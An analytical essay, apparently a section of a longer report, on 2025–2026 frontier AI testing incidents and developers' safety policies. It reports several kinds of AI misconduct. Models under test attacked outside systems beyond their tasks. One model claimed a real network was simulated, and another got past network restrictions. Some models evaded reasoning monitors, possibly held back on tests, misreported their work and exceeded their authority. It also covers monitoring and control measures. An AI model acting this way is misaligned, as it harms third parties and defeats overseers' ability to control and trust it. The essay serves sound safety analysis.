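In the July tests, nobody wanted an attack on outsiders, and the testers had switched off protections that might have prevented one. In the spying campaign, people chose the targets, and although the model's safeguards were on, they got past its refusals by tricking it.

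The campaign also shows why it matters what kind of attacker the testers assume. No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026, so an inability argument based on that range would still have looked sound in 2025, but it would have applied only to a model attacking alone. A skilled group could make the difficult decisions itself and still benefit from giving the model the long, repetitive work.

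### The risk created by testing

The inability argument is usually applied to release decisions, but the harm in July came before any such decision. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that models with harmful aims could cause damage before release, but in the Hugging Face attack the aim of passing the test was enough to cause it.

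Some of the conditions that make a capability test informative also make it dangerous. Testers remove filters and allow long runs to avoid underestimating what a model can do. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work, the more likely they were to join the message board. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it.

A test like this also relies on its own inability argument. Testers who put a model in an isolated environment assume that it cannot get out, often before they have measured how good it is at breaking into computer systems. This assumption was safe with weak models. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

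CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that, after these failures, tests should not reproduce real conditions perfectly. That seems right, but the developer then needs a larger safety margin, because a model that fails in a closed network might have succeeded with the tools and information available online. Telling a model that everything is simulated does not remove the danger. Mythos 5 kept citing the simulation as a reason to continue even when most of the evidence suggested that it was not in one.

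### How far the incidents can be generalised

These cases are difficult to turn into a rate. The first three Anthropic incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. All four involved seven runs, or one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. Neither figure is a good measure of the risk, because few of those transcripts would have involved both a hacking task and an accidental internet connection. When Anthropic simulated a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

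The total number of runs is clearest for AISI's incident. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). But all the runs came from a single exercise, and they were not independent because some agents used what others had left behind.

The same problem was far worse at OpenAI. METR says the company launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were probably a few per cent of the total. Nearly all the agents that found the message board joined in, but a tester who looked at a random sample of all the agents might have called the behaviour uncommon.

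All three organisations point out that customers do not use models in this condition. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary tests it designed after the incident, adding its product's instructions and software can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Even with the same reduction in July, about seven of the 700 would still have attacked, and a single agent had started the main message board.

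Most of the evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits and spent only six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates, approved the questions and could remove confidential information. METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or check OpenAI's report. Because it had far more material than it could read, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It found no sign of deception in the model's analysis but could not rule it out.

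A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that none has happened. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until four days later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones.

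### What testers changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It now requires high-risk agents to run inside separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should not let them out. It is also expanding its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Anthropic introduced monitors that can block an action as it happens, stricter rules for outside partners, and new pre-release tests, including an exercise with no permitted solution.

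AISI decided to stop allowing internet access by default and to require staff to justify it for each test. It also began work on live monitoring and on checks that every task has a permitted solution. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour by early August. On 1 October it published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and later that month it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

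Live monitoring is probably the most important of these changes, because staff in all three organisations understood what had happened only afterwards. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) that detection after the fact would not be enough. Monitors can also fail. Anthropic tested a new one, designed to review agents' reasoning after a run, on the transcripts of its first three incidents. It caught two of them but missed the attack by Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the network as simulated.

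## What developers and governments did with the results

The first if-then policies assumed that tests would show whether a model was above or below a threshold. From 2025 the leading developers had models they could not confidently place on either side, but they still had to decide whether to release them and with what protections. Those decisions show how long developers could rely on the inability argument and what they relied on afterwards.

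### From "too weak" to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the standard set. ASL-3 added stronger protection of the model's weights, and filters to stop people with limited resources and expertise from using the model to obtain chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3.

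An unclear result had therefore become a reason to strengthen safeguards, though it did not stop the release. That is closer to the burden of proof that Miotti and Wasil wanted than to the one Righetti assumed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place".

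Three months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it treated a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. Both ratings were precautionary because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either model had reached that level.

GPT-6 Astra went through the same stages much faster and one level higher. OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cyber-security if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

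On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, given how well the model had done in preliminary tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cited the Astra finding and the July break-in at Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

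On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI judged that Astra did meet the Critical definition. It released the model two days later.

| Date | Model | What the developer concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could no longer show that biological risk was low | Activated ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Possibly High in biology and chemistry | Treated it as High |
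| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Possibly High in cyber-security | Treated it as High |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the threshold for automating AI research, but hard to be sure | Published a report on the risk of sabotage |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Could not rule out Critical in cyber-security | Slowed development |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber-security | Released it with stronger protections |

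A developer could say "cannot rule out" of any strong model once its testers had run out of hard tests, so readers learn little about a model from the phrase alone. It mattered in August because OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies during development, so the doubt by itself changed how staff could use the model.

OpenAI released Astra despite the rating. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and monitoring among the new restrictions. At first, OpenAI let only a group of testers use the most advanced cyber abilities. Bowen and colleagues recommended roughly this approach for a dangerous model that reliably refuses harmful requests. They advised offering restricted access through the developer's own servers and not releasing the weights. Because OpenAI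 had already concluded that the model had dangerous cyber capabilities, the case for releasing it depended on these protections.

### What filled the gap when the tests ran out

Much of the new evidence on cyber-security came from experts who directed the model at real software. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel, and built working exploits for them. Demonstrations on real software avoid the usual doubts about proxy tasks.

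The definition still leaves much to judgement because it requires "many" hardened systems. The results for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, show how difficult that judgement is. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives figures from an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and V8, the browser's JavaScript engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

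In tests by Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI decided that these 15 failures, which could support rating the model below Critical, did not outweigh its successes. I think it decided correctly, because wrongly calling such a model safe would do much more harm than some unnecessary restrictions.

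The evidence on AI research is even less conclusive. Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

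One of those assessments was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. None of them thought that better scaffolding and tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff can notice weaknesses that automated tests don't cover, because they have used the model for their own work, where instructions are vague and priorities change.

But 16 colleagues who talk to each other every day do not provide 16 independent opinions. Even with independent opinions, if one in six of the company's researchers thought the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The staff also have an interest in the answer, because if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them.

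Anthropic did something similar anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. That seems a sensible way to handle a borderline case, because the safety of the decision then depends less on whether 16 people were right.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Astra was the first model it had released at that level. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi lists the five tests behind the rating, which include finding the cause of failed OpenAI experiments and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. He thinks the tests give an incomplete picture on their own but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally.

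Testers reached different conclusions about GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in biology. Its scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's own tests, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. Two experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. One blogger's best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and in effect held back. He may be right, as OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. But scores on tests of different skills often move in different directions, and the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI kept its High rating for biology and has begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical.

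### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it said in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are also too easy to support a strong argument that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

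By Bayes' rule, passing an easy test barely changes the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose experts see a 30% chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Almost every model that could help passes a virology quiz, but nine in ten strong models that couldn't help now pass it too, so a pass raises the probability only to about 32%. A pass was much stronger evidence when the quiz was still hard for most models. If only one in ten of the models that couldn't help had passed, a pass would have raised the probability from 30% to about 81%. Now only a failure would change the estimate much, and strong models rarely fail.

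Harder evidence is slow to collect, and the laboratory trial with novices, which Anthropic supported, did not settle the question.

There had been earlier signs that testing methods could not yet meet the rules' requirements. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for tests with a safety buffer large enough to give warning before a model trained with six times the computing power became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its existing techniques. It relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

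The ambiguity of the results made the thresholds less useful for persuading others than for guiding Anthropic's own decisions. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added safeguards anyway. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and few people will accept a burdensome restriction on the basis of uncertain evidence. Anthropic also says that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety.

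A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards needed for future levels. According to a RAND report on protecting model weights, which Anthropic cites, security that could stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

### The rewritten policy and the argument over it

Version 3.0 separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from the safeguards the whole industry would need at each level of capability. The old policy had combined the two. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals it calls public but not binding. Every three to six months, it publishes Risk Reports that describe what its models can do, how someone could use those abilities to cause harm and what protections are in place, and that estimate the overall risk. Outside experts must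 review these reports in certain circumstances.

Anthropic dropped its implied promise to stop training or releasing models, on its own if necessary, until the required safeguards were ready. METR had listed commitments to halt development among the common elements of companies' safety policies.

Anthropic has revised the text several times since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company can pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, effective 26 May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

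Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, led the rewrite at Anthropic and has defended it in a personal capacity. His argument is mainly about which goals change a company's behaviour. The ASL-3 goal of resisting jailbreaks was difficult but possible, and he thinks Anthropic would not have achieved it without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. The goals for later levels were understood to include protecting the model weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky sees no realistic way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years.

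He does not think a pause by one company would help. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. If Anthropic stopped before it could show that the danger was high, he expects most people would see it as a false alarm and be less likely to believe a later warning.

Karnofsky's most important point about capability tests is that the people who interpret them face pressure over what they conclude. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would force Anthropic to stop, with little visible benefit to the public, everyone involved had a reason to conclude that it had not. He says he felt enormous pressure to reach that conclusion, though he does not believe the company made an unreasonable call. A report that estimates the risk, with no automatic penalty for a high estimate, should be easier to write honestly.

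Karnofsky also answers several objections. The simplest is that a promise is worthless if the company drops it just before it becomes burdensome. He replies that the policy always allowed revisions, and that METR's first description of such policies included an escape clause for a developer whose competitors carried on regardless. He would rather change the policy openly and early than abandon it at the last moment.

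The reply describes the text accurately but does not fully answer the objection. A developer that used METR's escape clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the state that its work was no longer safe. That would have been extremely embarrassing, which gave developers much of their reason to keep the promise. The new policy's disclosure duty is milder. A company that goes ahead with a high-risk model has to explain in its Risk Report how it compares with competitors and what it has done to raise the alarm.

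Another objection is that nothing in the new policy ensures that the reports or the roadmap will be good. Karnofsky agrees, and hopes that outsiders will compare companies' documents and criticise the weak ones. There is also a worry that other developers will take the change as permission to lower their own standards. He replies that no leading company would have paused for long because of a voluntary policy anyway. If he is right, regulators are better off knowing that they cannot leave the matter to the companies.

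His account of the pressure on testers supports the rewrite, but it also supports having someone other than the developer judge the models. If a developer has too much at stake to judge its own models, an outsider could do so and the consequences could stay as they were. The provisions for outside review partly do this.

Earlier events suggest the concern is justified. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It first activated ASL-3 that same month. Anthropic called the revision minor, and protecting against such insiders may well have been unrealistic, but the company both decided what the standard covered and had to meet it.

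### Safety cases for training

When developers can't argue that a model is too weak to do harm, they have to argue that something would stop it. OpenAI set out its version of that argument for models in training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Buhl and colleagues had included training in their 2024 definition of what a safety case could cover. The early templates, however, dealt mostly with releasing a finished model, while the July attack came from models still inside the company.

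The guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should check training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, and penalise models that try to hack the test environment. They should also attack their own isolated environments with copies of the model from partway through training, to find the gaps before a full run. Records of what agents did should be stored in a form that nobody can edit, a direct response to the falsified transcripts of July.

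The automated graders that reward a model should also not have access to its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well but is less useful for monitoring.

卜's Chinese news report on the same guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains how OpenAI wants to prevent a safety case from becoming a formality. A second employee writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

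These procedures are much better than those in place in June, when staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue. But the people with the veto all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

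The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system already in operation at OpenAI that can stop any research job there. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before it generates an answer, and permission is refused if someone has stopped the job. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, every request is blocked until it recovers. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case.

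A second model monitors each frontier training run and can trigger a stop. OpenAI says this monitor caught an incident in September, in which a model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

A developer that relies on monitoring assumes that the model can't hide what it is doing from the monitor, which is another claim about what the model is unable to do. Testers can check this by telling a model to evade the monitor and counting how often it succeeds. The assumption is becoming less safe. InfoQ reports a substantial decline in how well monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

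The safety reports reflect this change of emphasis. In 2023, the main question for Barnes's team was whether GPT-4 could copy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 50 pages on the model's behaviour and how well people can monitor it before the chapter on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI has also let outsiders check parts of the argument. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Apollo is to place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If all four held, they would provide considerable reassurance even about a model capable of doing harm.

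thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that Sam Altman had pledged access like that of an employee, and that this falls short of it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

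### A model held back for how it behaved

On the day OpenAI published its training guidelines, it also said that it had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to the user.

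The decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra came from tests of propensity (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do), which developers had tried to do without. A capability threshold would not have led to the same decision. OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level in cyber-security, so another model at that level could have gone ahead if it had strong safeguards.

A model that recognises a behaviour test can pass it by behaving well, so a failure is more convincing than a pass. If a model misleads its users in tests, when it has the most reason to be careful, the developer has learned something definite. OpenAI also gave up a planned release when intense competition with Anthropic gave it a strong reason to go ahead, which is evidence that a bad result in a behaviour test can stop a product.

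OpenAI's requirements for the successor are less clear. After the September incident, the company paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after shelving the earlier version.

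According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. Honest reporting to the user was also one of the two areas in which the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. GPT-6.2 Astra also resisted jailbreaks less well at first, so OpenAI adjusted which requests the model refuses. Jain's explanation in September contained no figures, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the standard or whether the standard has since changed.

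OpenAI compensated partly by making GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals of risky cyber requests stricter by default, which leaves it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, sets out a sequence of protections: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour when customers do.

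By December OpenAI wanted common rules for all developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI suggests that the first check should cover how well people can monitor a model. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could be used alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

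The proposal keeps the "if X, then Y" form of 2023 but changes both X and Y. X would be a measure of general ability, which is easier to agree on than whether a model could help a terrorist, but less closely connected to any particular harm. Y would depend on evidence that the safeguards work. The proposal does not specify how high the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

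### What the law asks for

The main legal regimes mostly require developers to have, publish and follow the kind of policy that companies had adopted voluntarily. None requires a developer to prove that a model is incapable of serious harm. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice have begun to require frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk.

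The EU code is the most demanding of these. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory has to test its most capable models, with enough elicitation to avoid underestimating them. It must put safeguards in place, decide before release that the remaining risk is acceptable, and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code requires evidence about both ability and safeguards, but the developer proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable.

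SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, and must report serious incidents to the state. The law does not set its own threshold or require particular tests, so a developer with a weak policy can comply by describing that policy accurately.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both sets of rules. The framework covers models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. Only the provision on internal models could apply to a model like the research model in the July attack, which no customer was going to use.

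Illinois adds audits, which can establish whether a developer followed its own policy. This is more than disclosure alone achieves, but such an audit is only as strict as the policy. The United States government's cyber tests of August 2026 directly assess what models can do, but they are voluntary, so a developer that expects an unwelcome result can decline to take part.
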